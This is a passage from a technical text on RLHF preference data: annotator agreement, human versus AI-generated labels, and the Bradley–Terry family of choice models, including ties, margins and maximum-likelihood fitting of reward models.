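Recent measurements of agreement cover about the same range. *AttuneBench* (2026), a benchmark of emotional intelligence in language models, had three people compare responses within conversations. *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data automatically, checked agreement on 300 prompts with responses from two models. Two members of Banerjee's team each judged 50 comparisons on helpfulness and 50 on summaries.

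| Human annotators | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| *AttuneBench*, average of three pairs of people | 57.6% | −0.02 to 0.23 |
| *TaP* | nearly 80% | not given |
| Banerjee and colleagues, helpfulness | 80% | 0.58 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, summaries | 60% | 0.21 |

Agreement depends on the pairs being compared as well as on the annotators, so these figures do not rank the annotators by quality. If labels follow the logistic function, two annotators agree 79% of the time when the responses differ by 2 in reward, but only 53% of the time when they differ by 0.5. A developer who compares responses from very different models will therefore see more agreement than one who samples both from the same model. This could explain why OpenAI's unscreened group agreed more than its screened one, if the two groups judged different comparisons.

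Graded answers call for a weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports 0.268 for a dataset with four annotations per pair, while Wang and colleagues report 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference. Much of this gap may come from the filtering, which keeps the three most similar answers. If five people each toss a coin, at least three always get the same side, so this filtering would turn pure chance into perfect agreement. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which covers an earlier dataset in the series, describes the same selection, along with clearer guidelines and the removal of annotators who often disagreed with others. Agreement on helpfulness started low and rose to 0.706, but it is impossible to tell how much of the rise came from better judgements rather than from discarding disagreement.

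### Carelessness, missing opinions and real disagreement

The 72.6% agreement rate between InstructGPT's annotators could arise in two very different ways. The annotators might all have the same preferences but enter the wrong answer 16.4% of the time. Two of them then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $0.836^2+0.164^2\approx0.726$. Alternatively, they might make no mistakes but be evenly divided on 54.8% of the pairs. Two of them then agree on all the remaining pairs and on half of the divided ones, which also gives 72.6%. More careful work would raise agreement only in the first case.

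Showing annotators the same pair twice would distinguish carelessness from real disagreement. Careless annotators would contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, while those who really disagree would repeat their answers every time. Few datasets include such repeats. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found repeats in two datasets where people gave scores out of 100. In one of these, PRISM, the same annotator scored both exchanges in 683 near-identical pairs, and the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

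In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people score how harmful a prompt is. Scores for similar prompts differed by at least 15 points in 36% of cases, but more than half of all the cases involved prompts that the team thought should get different scores. Where the team considered two prompts equivalent, 17% of the score pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

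Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness does not explain all such contradictions. People often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One annotator gave the same neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye is a good role model scores of 87 and 54, and may have seen it as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. The team sorted 44 contradictory scores for identical exchanges in PRISM and attributed 25 to the absence of any real opinion, 14 to opinions formed on the spot and 4 to errors such as misreading. The researchers inferred these causes from the content and did not ask the annotators. The evidence also concerns scores rather than choices, and an annotator whose scores vary by 20 points might still choose the same response every time when comparing two.

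Inconsistency can also shift the result in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Errors that cancelled out would not produce such a shift. Part of the pattern may come from the scale, though, because a person who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

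Repeating a question also doesn't reveal whether annotators interpret it differently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each can answer consistently and still disagree with the other. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators or statistically comparing how groups respond to related items. A developer might personalise the model if the annotators want different things, but rewriting the question is better if they have only read it differently.

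### Length and formatting

Annotators may prefer a longer response because it includes a step that the shorter one leaves out, or because it looks more thorough. Their guidelines also influence which response they choose. OpenAI's instructions for its final evaluations warned against overly long or rambling answers. Wang and colleagues told annotators who considered two responses tied to lean slightly towards the shorter one, and to favour responses that paragraphs, lists or tables made easier to read. If a reward model trained on these labels scores responses with lists more highly, that is partly a result of the instructions.

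*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) told annotators to focus on substance and examined the reasons they wrote for their choices. A language model sorted the reasons by topic and found stylistic factors in only 5.9% of them, which the paper takes as a sign that the guidance worked. But the guidance also gave annotators good reason to write about substance, and they may not have noticed when a neat layout influenced them.

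In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) tested what predicts annotators' choices without relying on stated reasons. They trained ten models to predict the choices in Anthropic's 2022 data, first from the text alone and then with four added measurements: the response's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal and how similar it was to the prompt. ROC-AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, stayed below 0.74 with text alone and reached 0.84 with the added measurements. Each measurement had only a weak effect by itself, and combinations mattered more. The improvement therefore cannot be attributed to length, and in data about harmful requests, refusals may explain more of it.

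Neither result shows how much a label changes when only an answer's length or layout changes. A developer could measure this by giving annotators the same answer as a paragraph and as a list, or with and without padding, and counting how often they prefer each version.

### Labels from AI models

Some labels need no judge. Lambert gives the example of asking a model to describe the ocean twice, once with an instruction to use only lower-case letters and once without. The response to the prompt with the instruction becomes $y_w$ for that prompt, and a few lines of code can check that it contains no capitals.

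For open-ended prompts, developers let a language model compare the responses. GPT-4 did this for UltraFeedback and Nectar, two datasets from 2023. Wang and colleagues object that GPT-4 scores only 86.0% on RewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better response, and that it favours its own responses and those of models trained to write like it. They also criticise RewardBench, partly because GPT-4 supplied some of the answers the test counts as correct, so the 86.0% is at best a rough guide.

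Banerjee and colleagues, for example, built synthetic preference datasets. An 8-billion-parameter model played a randomly chosen persona, wrote the user's side of a conversation and produced two candidate final replies. A second model, Qwen-3-32B, compared the two replies 32 times in random order, and the majority vote decided the label. On average, 92% of the votes matched the majority for helpfulness and 88% for summaries. The voting cost $1,053 of the $1,068 spent on the helpfulness set.

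Repeated votes average out random variation in the judge's choices, but not a bias that affects every vote. As with human answers, a 17 to 15 result and a 32 to 0 result each become one triple, and only exact ties are dropped.

AI judges agree with one another more than people do. *TaP* found agreement above 90% between models and around 80% or higher between models and people, reaching 90.33% in one case. *TaP* concludes that the models' labels reliably reflect human preferences. The figures support this for the 300 prompts tested, but agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, since models with similar training can make the same mistakes.

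Wang and colleagues describe Skywork-Preference (2024) as a combination of selected datasets, some labelled by people and others by AI models. When a dataset mixes annotators, the share of pairs from each source affects the fitted reward.

### What a fixed budget buys

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic data at equal spending, whereas earlier comparisons used equal numbers of examples. They estimated that a human-labelled pair cost $1.30, based on a 2022 Anthropic project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 examples. A synthetic pair cost 1.02 cents for helpfulness and 1.94 cents for summaries. At these rates, $1,000 buys 769 human-labelled pairs or about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs.

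The team trained Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, first by supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses and then by DPO on the pairs. Budgets ranged from 100 to 1,000 dollars, with an extra level of 13,000 dollars for human data, and the team ran each configuration twice. Another AI judge, gpt-oss-20b, scored each model by comparing its responses to 2,048 test prompts with the preferred responses in the test set. The win rate is the share of comparisons the trained model won.

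On helpfulness, models trained on synthetic data made most of their gains within the first few hundred dollars of spending. The win rate then levelled off for Llama and Qwen, while Olmo's fell from 0.876 to 0.794 at 1,000 dollars. Models trained on human data from HelpSteer3 stayed close to their untrained level up to 1,000 dollars. At 13,000 dollars, human data gave Llama and Qwen higher win rates than their best results with synthetic data, but Olmo still did better with synthetic data.

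On summaries, human data did not catch up at any budget. Llama reached 0.72 with synthetic data and 0.59 with 13,000 dollars' worth of human data. Qwen, which could already summarise fairly well, got worse before it got better:

| Human pairs | Cost in dollars | Qwen's win rate on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 230 | 300 | 0.20 |
| 769 | 1,000 | 0.28 |
| 3,000 | 3,900 | 0.31 |
| 6,000 | 7,800 | 0.42 |
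| 10,000 | 13,000 | 0.52 |
| 12,000 | 15,600 | 0.53 |

When the team split 13,000 dollars between the two sources, with 95% to 99% going to human data, average win rates were nearly always lower than with the better source alone. For Llama's summaries they were lower than with either source alone, at 0.52 to 0.56. Varying the assumed cost of a human pair between 1.00 and 1.60 dollars changed none of the main findings.

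Human datasets also differed from each other. Every model trained on Stanford Human Preferences performed worse than it had before that training. The dataset's labels come from Reddit scores, and a comment counts as preferred if it outscored an earlier comment on the same post. These scores also reflect humour and visibility, and forum comments do not resemble an assistant's replies.

The win rates depend heavily on the AI judge, gpt-oss-20b. It agreed with the two human checkers 72% and 76% of the time on helpfulness, and 78% and 66% of the time on summaries. This is about as often as the checkers agreed with each other, but with only 50 comparisons per task, each figure has a standard error of around 6 percentage points. Because AI models both labelled the synthetic pairs and scored the results, any bias that the models share but people lack favours synthetic data.

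The judge was instructed to reject summaries that are not concise before considering coverage or accuracy. Models trained on synthetic data wrote summaries averaging 92 tokens, compared with 213 for those trained on human data, so some of their advantage on summaries may come from that instruction. The models trained on synthetic data also wrote shorter responses on helpfulness, where the instructions did not mention length.

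The synthetic and human pairs also contain different responses, so the results cannot show that AI labels are better than human ones. To test the labels, people and an AI model would have to label the same pairs. For a developer with a few hundred dollars and a model of this size, the study still supports starting with synthetic pairs, although an AI model's judgements determined what counted as good.

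### Three readings of a label

Whether human or AI labels are better also depends on what the labels are supposed to represent. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possibilities, which it calls extension, evidence and authority.

Under *extension*, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time to consider. In that case, a developer should hire people who think as the designers do, ask questions such as "Which best fits company policy?", check the answers against the designers' own and overrule any that differ. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension because of its screening test and because Ouyang and colleagues write that they were aligning the models to their own preferences as researchers.

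Under *evidence*, an annotator's answer is a reason to believe something. A developer who wants to know whether a medical claim is true needs experts, and agreement among them is a sensible check. To learn what a community finds offensive, the developer needs a representative sample or people who know the community well, and a low agreement rate may accurately reflect disagreement within the community. Coyne puts Anthropic's 2022 work here because Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not select them for agreement. On this reading, the 63% agreement rate is not necessarily a fault in the data.

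Under *authority*, the annotators' choice counts because of whom they represent, somewhat like a jury's. They need to be a random and representative sample and to know how the developer will use their answers, and the designers must not correct those answers. InstructGPT's contractors would not meet these conditions. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35.

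Coyne mainly objects that developers mix these purposes without noticing. A panel cannot represent the public if the developer has removed everyone who disagrees with the designers. When developers ask for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" responses without saying by whose standard, some annotators may guess at company policy while others follow their own views. Coyne suspects that this explains some of the low agreement rates. He recommends splitting the task into separate questions and choosing a purpose for each. A developer might ask doctors about medical accuracy, its own staff about tone and a representative panel about contested political topics. But a single reward model produces one number, so someone still has to decide how much each answer counts towards it.

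The purpose also affects how to store a split vote. Suppose three of five annotators prefer response A and two prefer B. Under extension, the two who prefer B are probably mistaken, and one label for A is enough. If the labels are evidence about a community, the 60:40 split is the finding and should stay in the data. Under authority, a majority vote may decide the label, though Coyne notes that fairness to minority groups can call for another rule. If the developer stores all five labels, the fitted reward difference is 0.41, as for any 60:40 split. If the developer stores only the majority's label, the likelihood keeps rising as the difference grows, so the data for this pair set no limit on it.

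## The Bradley–Terry model of preference labels

A 60:40 split between annotators corresponds to a reward difference of 0.41 only if the logistic function links rewards to choices. This link follows from a *random-utility model* of how an annotator chooses.

### From latent reward to choice

Suppose that every response has a latent reward $r^*(x,y)$, which an annotator perceives imperfectly. The annotator's impression of a response is its reward plus random noise $\varepsilon$, with an independent draw for each response, and the annotator picks the response with the higher impression. Writing $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the two rewards,

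$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=P(r_1+\varepsilon_1>r_2+\varepsilon_2).$$

The Bradley–Terry model results if the noise has a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with $P(\varepsilon\le t)=\exp(-e^{-t})$. To find the probability, take each possible impression $u$ of $y_1$, multiply its density by the chance that the impression of $y_2$ falls below $u$, and integrate. The substitution $s=e^{-u}$ makes the integral easy:

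$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{r_1-u}\,e^{-e^{r_1-u}}\,e^{-e^{r_2-u}}\,du=\int_0^\infty e^{r_1}e^{-s(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})}\,ds=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2).$$

Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. A beats B with probability $\sigma(1)\approx0.73$, B beats C with the same probability, and A beats C with probability $\sigma(2)\approx0.88$. The third probability follows from the first two because the log odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, are 1 for each of the first two comparisons and add up to 2 for the third. Real labels may not satisfy this restriction.

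The noise in the Bradley–Terry model can represent differences between annotators or variation within one annotator. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the model by assuming that each annotator misjudges each response by a fixed personal amount. Each annotator would then always give the same answer to the same comparison, and the label is random only because the annotator is drawn at random from a population. The same formula also fits a single person whose judgement varies from moment to moment. Labels collected once per annotator are not enough to distinguish these two cases.

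Normal noise gives the Thurstone (1927), or probit, model, which replaces $\sigma$ with the cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$. The two models give similar probabilities when the reward difference is small. If the normal noise is scaled so that both give the better response a 0.73 probability of winning at a difference of 1, then at a difference of 2 the probability is 0.88 under Bradley–Terry and 0.89 under Thurstone. They diverge at larger differences. At a difference of 5, the worse response wins 0.67% of the time under Bradley–Terry and 0.10% under Thurstone. Sun, Shen and Ton trace the preference for the logistic form to the literature on chess ratings, where it was favoured for its empirical fit and mathematical convenience.

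### Rankings

The same account covers an annotator who forms an impression of several responses and sorts them. With Gumbel noise, the probability of a complete order is the same as if the annotator picked the best response from the full set, then the best of those remaining, and so on. This is the *Plackett–Luce model*. For the order $y_{(1)},\dots,y_{(K)}$ with rewards $r_{(1)},\dots,r_{(K)}$,

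$$P(y_{(1)}\succ\dots\succ y_{(K)}\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac{e^{r_{(k)}}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r_{(j)}}}.$$

With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, A comes first with probability $7.39/(7.39+2.72+1)\approx0.67$, and B then beats C with probability 0.73. The order A, B, C has probability 0.49, and the reverse order has probability 0.02. The probabilities of the three orders that put A above B sum to 0.73, which matches the pairwise model.

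### What the model assumes

The model gives each response a single number, its reward, and the probability of choosing one response over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Suppose that A′ is A with a spelling mistake corrected, and that C takes a different approach. Annotators choose A′ over A 95% of the time, but the spelling hardly matters when they compare either version with C, and they choose each over C half the time. Under the model, the comparisons with C imply that A and A′ have equal rewards, but the direct comparison implies that their rewards differ by 2.94.

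Under the Bradley–Terry model, all annotators also share one reward function. If half the annotators in a pool follow rewards of 4, 2 and 0 for A, B and C, and the other half choose at random, each half satisfies the model exactly. Across the whole pool, A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 69% of the time. A single reward function that matched those rates would have A beat C 83% of the time, but in this pool A beats C only 74% of the time.

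The Bradley–Terry model also cannot represent cyclic preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability two thirds. The model equates log odds with reward differences, which must sum to zero around the cycle, but the log odds in this example sum to $3\log2\approx2.08$. Such a cycle can arise even when every annotator is consistent, for example if a third of them rank the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B.

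Multiplying the label probabilities to get the likelihood requires the labels to be independent given the rewards. Pairs taken from a single ranking are not independent because they never form a cycle, whereas three independent comparisons of responses with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 would form one 12.7% of the time. Independence also fails when an annotator who dislikes bulleted lists labels hundreds of pairs, because that dislike affects all of them.

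Plackett–Luce assumes that the odds of preferring one response to another do not depend on which other responses are shown. Suppose annotators are evenly divided between a meat recipe and a vegetarian one, and the interface adds a paraphrase of the meat recipe. If all three have equal rewards, Plackett–Luce gives each a one-in-three chance of coming first, so the vegetarian recipe's chance falls from 50% to 33%. But the half of annotators who preferred the vegetarian recipe would probably still put it first. Near-duplicates are a risk whenever annotators rank several samples from one model, as they did for InstructGPT.

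The model assigns ties zero probability, since two impressions with continuous noise are never exactly equal. But an annotator comparing "The answer is 56" with "It is 56" may see no meaningful difference. The label is then close to a coin toss if the interface forces a choice, and the model cannot represent it if the interface allows a tie.

### What labels cannot determine

Adding any function of the prompt, $c(x)$, to the reward $r(x,y)$ leaves every label probability unchanged, because $c(x)$ cancels in the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The reward is therefore *identifiable* only up to a function of the prompt. Unlimited data would determine the differences in reward between responses to a prompt, but not the overall level of those rewards.

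*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) works through an example about keeping or replacing an engine, in which mileage corresponds to the prompt and the action corresponds to the response.

| Mileage | Action | Original reward | Shifted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Low | Replace | −0.50 | −1.26 |
| High | Keep | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| High | Replace | −0.50 | −0.40 |

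Both sets of rewards predict that an annotator prefers keeping the engine 82% of the time at low mileage and 67% of the time at high mileage. But keeping a low-mileage engine scores 0.80 more than keeping a high-mileage one in the original set, and 0.06 less in the shifted set. A reward of 3 for a poem and 1 for a proof, written for different prompts, is therefore no evidence that the poem is the better response. The level a trained network produces for each prompt comes from the network's form and training procedure, not from any comparison between prompts. Liu and colleagues say the usual remedies are to adopt a convention that fixes the level or to read the scores only as comparisons. The shift doesn't change which policy maximises the KL-penalised objective, because it adds the same amount for every policy. But it can mislead a developer who uses raw scores to decide which prompts the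 model handles badly.

Responses to the same prompt also need to be linked by comparisons. If annotators compare A only with B and C only with D, the labels give no information about the difference between A and C. Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks language models by people's votes, has many such links. Sun, Shen and Ton cite 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. In reward modelling, a response typically appears in only one comparison, so the links have to come from features that responses share. *ResponseRank* (2025) therefore treats reward comparisons as meaningful only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect.

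Annotators can link prompts by comparing a response to one prompt with a response to another. Sun, Shen and Ton recommend this and prove that it raises the average share of correct labels when the rewards for each prompt follow a symmetric, single-peaked distribution. Pairs from different prompts tend to differ more in reward, and larger differences are easier to judge. But the proof assumes that annotators are equally reliable on both kinds of pair when the reward difference is the same. Choosing between a good poem and a passable mathematical proof may be harder than choosing between two poems whose rewards differ by the same amount, and it is unclear what the choice would mean.

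The unit of reward is a convention too. If the noise has scale $\tau$, the choice probability is $\sigma((r_1-r_2)/\tau)$, so rewards of 2, 1 and 0 with $\tau=1$ give the same choice probabilities as rewards of 20, 10 and 0 with $\tau=10$. The standard model sets $\tau=1$ for every prompt and annotator. If annotators are less consistent when judging poetry than arithmetic, the model assigns smaller reward differences to poems, even if the poems differ just as much in quality. The effect of the KL coefficient $\beta$ depends on the unit of reward.

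*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) drops the fixed unit and estimates a separate noise level for each response. It shows that pairwise labels then determine neither the level nor the scale of the rewards. The paper therefore adds information about individual responses, called anchors, and proves that two anchors per response are enough to determine both the average reward and the noise.

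### Ties

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang et al., 2024) applies two older extensions of Bradley–Terry that allow ties to language models. Rao and Kupper (1967) reasoned that a judge cannot perceive very small differences. They added a threshold $\alpha$, so that for a reward difference $d$ the first response wins with probability $\sigma(d-\alpha)$, the second with probability $\sigma(-d-\alpha)$, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. Davidson (1970) instead kept the odds between the two responses at $e^d$ and made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities.

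For a reward difference of 1, with both extensions set so that equally good responses tie half the time, the predictions are as follows:

| Model | Better response wins | Worse response wins | Tie | Better response's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0% | 73.1% |
| Rao–Kupper | 47.5% | 10.9% | 41.5% | 81.3% |
| Davidson | 38.7% | 14.3% | 47.0% | 73.1% |

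Discarding ties before fitting Bradley–Terry leaves a reward difference of 1 unchanged under Davidson's model but inflates it to 1.47 under Rao and Kupper's. Whether dropping ties distorted InstructGPT's rewards therefore depends on how its contractors decided that two responses were tied, which cannot be inferred from the remaining labels.

Chen, Yang and colleagues found that adding near-tied pairs to the training data for ordinary DPO made translations and summaries worse, while DPO variants that model the probability of a tie could use these pairs without this decline. They identified the ties using automatic scores rather than annotators. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024), which also models ties explicitly, lists the lack of human-labelled data with ties as a limitation of its experiments.

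### Graded preferences

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) used annotators' ratings of how much better the preferred response was to replace $\sigma(d)$ with $\sigma(d-m)$. The *margin* $m$ was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better" or unsure. A variant with smaller margins used 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. When $m=3$, a reward difference of $d=3$ gives only $\sigma(0)=0.5$, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. The margins improved accuracy on pairs that differed clearly, and the larger margins improved it further.

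Meta dropped the margin a year later. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the margin helped less as the amount of data grew. *HelpSteer2-Preference* instead multiplied each label's loss, the negative logarithm of its probability, by a strength from 1 to 3. A "much better" label then has the same effect as three identical labels. When the model already scores the preferred response in such a pair 3 points higher, the loss is 0.15, compared with 0.69 for the margin version, so training does less to widen the gap. Wang and colleagues chose this scaled version for HelpSteer3-Preference because the earlier work had found it better than both the ordinary and the margin versions.

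In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that none of these adjustments comes from a model of how people choose a rating. In Llama 2's case, for example, annotators pick the better response and one of four ratings, so there are eight possible answers. When the two responses are equally good, the eight values of $\sigma(d-m)$ under Llama 2's margins add up to 1.87 rather than 1, so they can't be the probabilities of those answers.

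Afsharrad and colleagues use an *ordered logit* instead. The annotator perceives a noisy reward difference, and thresholds divide the possible values into ratings. For example, thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2 create five ratings. If the true difference is 1 in A's favor, the probabilities are 27% for "A is much better", 35% for "A is slightly better", 20% for a tie, 13% for "B is slightly better" and 5% for "B is much better". Rao and Kupper's model is the special case with two thresholds, at $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. Training estimates the thresholds along with the reward, so they don't have to be set by hand. On held-out data, the predicted rating was within one level of the annotator's about 85% of the time. With a single set of thresholds, the model assumes that everyone uses the scale in the same way, which may not hold for the two vendors behind HelpSteer3-Preference.

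*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) avoids rating scales because people use them inconsistently. Instead, an annotator sees two preferences, such as A over B and C over D, and decides which is stronger. If A over B is stronger, the current estimate of $r(C)-r(D)$ becomes its margin. The two pairs can come from different prompts, but the method compares only reward differences, so it still leaves the reward level of each prompt undetermined. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, one version of the method predicted held-out preferences about 8 percentage points more accurately than the best alternative, even though one alternative had access to the true margins. The strength labels came from differences between AI-assigned scores, so the test does not show how reliably people can judge which preference is stronger.

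Margins can also help fix the scale. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each prompt its own noise level and shows that margins known in fixed reward units can determine it. This requires at least two comparisons for the same prompt, with margins that changes in the rewards alone cannot explain. Many preference datasets don't meet this requirement because they have only one comparison per prompt.

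### The case for the model

In his book on RLHF, Lambert calls Bradley–Terry "a useful approximation of human preferences that often works well". It turns pairwise choices into one score per response, which reinforcement learning needs, without extra parameters for annotators, ties or noise levels.

Defenders of the Bradley–Terry model also argue that it can rank responses correctly even when its probabilities are wrong. Suppose the true choice probability is some other increasing function of the reward difference, as in Thurstone's model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* presents a theorem that, with unlimited labels and a separate reward for each response, the fitted Bradley–Terry reward ranks responses by their chance of beating a randomly drawn rival. A response with a higher true reward has a better chance against every rival, so the fitted order is correct, provided that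 a single true reward function underlies all the labels.

Sun, Shen and Ton assume only that annotators choose the better response at least half the time, and more often as the reward difference grows. They prove that a model that predicts the labels well enough will also order most pairs correctly, but the theorem requires it to match more than 85% of the labels. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. At that rate, even a perfect model could match at most about 84% of the labels, so the theorem offers no guarantee for data this noisy. Sun, Shen and Ton also argue that Bradley–Terry is unnecessary, because an ordinary classifier that predicts whether a response will win can also rank responses. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) assumes even less. It updates the policy using only estimates of which option is better, without knowing the function that links rewards to choices.

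Choosing the best of several sampled responses only requires rewards that rank them correctly, but KL-penalised training also depends on the size of the reward differences. In the earlier example with two responses and $\beta=0.5$, doubling the reward difference of 0.69 would preserve the order but raise the better response's share from 80% to 94%.

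## Fitting the reward model by maximum likelihood

The sizes of the fitted reward differences come from maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the $\theta$ that makes the recorded labels most probable. For $n$ pairs with independent labels, the likelihood is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i})-r_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

Multiplying hundreds of thousands of probabilities gives a number too small for a computer to store. The logarithm turns the product into a sum and has its maximum at the same $\theta$. A minus sign then turns the maximisation into a minimisation, which is what training software performs. Each pair contributes the loss

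$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\log\sigma(\Delta),\qquad \Delta=r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l).$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two responses have equal scores, 0.05 when the preferred one scores 3 points higher, and 3.05 when it scores 3 points lower.

### How much each pair changes the parameters

The derivative of $\log\sigma(\Delta)$ is $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, so the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_w)-\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

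A training step moves $\theta$ slightly against this gradient, which raises the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's. The factor $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ is the model's probability that the annotator would prefer the rejected response. It is 0.5 at $\Delta=0$, 0.05 at $\Delta=3$ and 0.95 at $\Delta=-3$. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore contribute little, and most of the change comes from pairs that it ranks wrongly or scores almost equally.

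The same factor gives mistaken labels a lot of weight. If the model scores one response 3 points higher and an annotator picks the other by accident, the gradient from that label is about 20 times as large as the gradient from a correct label on the same pair. With one mistaken label for every 20 correct ones, the gradients cancel when the fitted difference is $\log 20\approx3.0$.

### Logistic regression on feature differences

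Before its last layer, a language model turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, or *features*, written $\phi(x,y)$. The list has 4,096 entries in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in the largest GPT-3. Suppose the developer keeps these features fixed and fits only a weight for each, so that $r_\eta(x,y)=\eta^\top\phi(x,y)$. Then

$$\Delta=\eta^\top\big[\phi(x,y_w)-\phi(x,y_l)\big],$$

and the problem becomes, as Liu and colleagues point out, a logistic regression on feature differences. It has no intercept, and any feature with the same value for both responses, such as the length of the prompt, cancels out. The log-likelihood is concave in $\eta$, so training cannot get stuck at a local maximum. That guarantee no longer holds when training also changes the layers that compute the features, as it usually does.

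In an example with two features, correctness (1 or 0) and length in hundreds of words, both weights start at zero. An annotator prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one that is 50 words shorter, so the feature difference is (1, 0.5) and the factor $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ is 0.5. With a step of size 0.2, this one label raises the weight on correctness to 0.1 and the weight on length to 0.05. The model can now also compare answers that nobody has labelled. For example, it scores a correct answer $0.1-0.05=0.05$ higher than an incorrect one that is 100 words longer.

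### Infinite estimates

The smallest case has two responses and one unknown, the difference $d$ between their rewards. If annotators prefer A in 7 comparisons out of 10, the log-likelihood is $7\log\sigma(d)+3\log(1-\sigma(d))$. Its derivative, $7-10\,\sigma(d)$, is zero when $\sigma(d)=0.7$, so the estimate of $d$ is $\log(7/3)\approx0.85$.

If A wins all 10 comparisons, the derivative is $10(1-\sigma(d))$, which is positive for every finite $d$. The likelihood rises from 0.62 at $d=3$ to 0.94 at $d=5$ and 0.9995 at $d=10$ but never reaches its upper limit of 1, so the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) calls such an estimate a faithful summary of the likelihood but rarely a satisfactory prediction, since a few wins do not show that the loser could never win.

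With more than two items, the estimates are finite only if every way of dividing the items into two groups leaves each group with at least one win against the other. Ford published this condition in 1957. The corresponding problem in logistic regression is called *separation*, and *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* applies results about it to paired comparisons. For a reward model with fixed features, the labels are separable if some set of weights scores every preferred response above the rejected one. Doubling those weights doubles every $\Delta$ and raises the likelihood each time, so no finite weights maximize it.

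Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) show in *Iterative Data Smoothing* how a single comparison can distort the fitted rewards. Option 1 has a true reward of 1, and options 2 and 3 have rewards of 0. Annotators compare options 1 and 2 a thousand times but options 1 and 3 only once. With probability 0.73, option 1 wins the single comparison and its fitted advantage over option 3 is infinite. With probability 0.27, option 3 wins, and a policy that maximises the fitted reward always chooses it. The thousand comparisons between options 1 and 2 don't prevent this, because each option has its own separate reward. In RLHF data, most pairs have just one label, so fitting a separate reward for every response would make nearly all the estimates infinite.

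### What keeps the estimates finite

Sharing parameters across prompts is part of the answer. Suppose ten prompts each have one labelled pair, and the responses in each pair differ only in whether they include a worked example. If the response with the example wins seven times, the weight on that feature is again $\log(7/3)$, even with one label per pair. But a network with enough features can also distinguish the three exceptions, which makes the labels separable again. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters and at most about 1.2 million pairs, so sharing parameters was not enough by itself.

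Stopping early also keeps the estimates finite. Suppose a single pair has one label, and $d$ starts at 0 and increases by $1-\sigma(d)$ on every pass over the data. After one pass, $d$ is 0.5 and the predicted probability is 62%. After 10 passes, $d$ is 2.3 and the probability is 91%, and after 100 passes they are 4.6 and 99%. The estimate grows without bound, but slowly, so its size depends on the number of passes. Ziegler and colleagues stopped after one pass, or *epoch*, as did Ouyang and colleagues. For InstructGPT, further epochs quickly worsened predictions on validation data.

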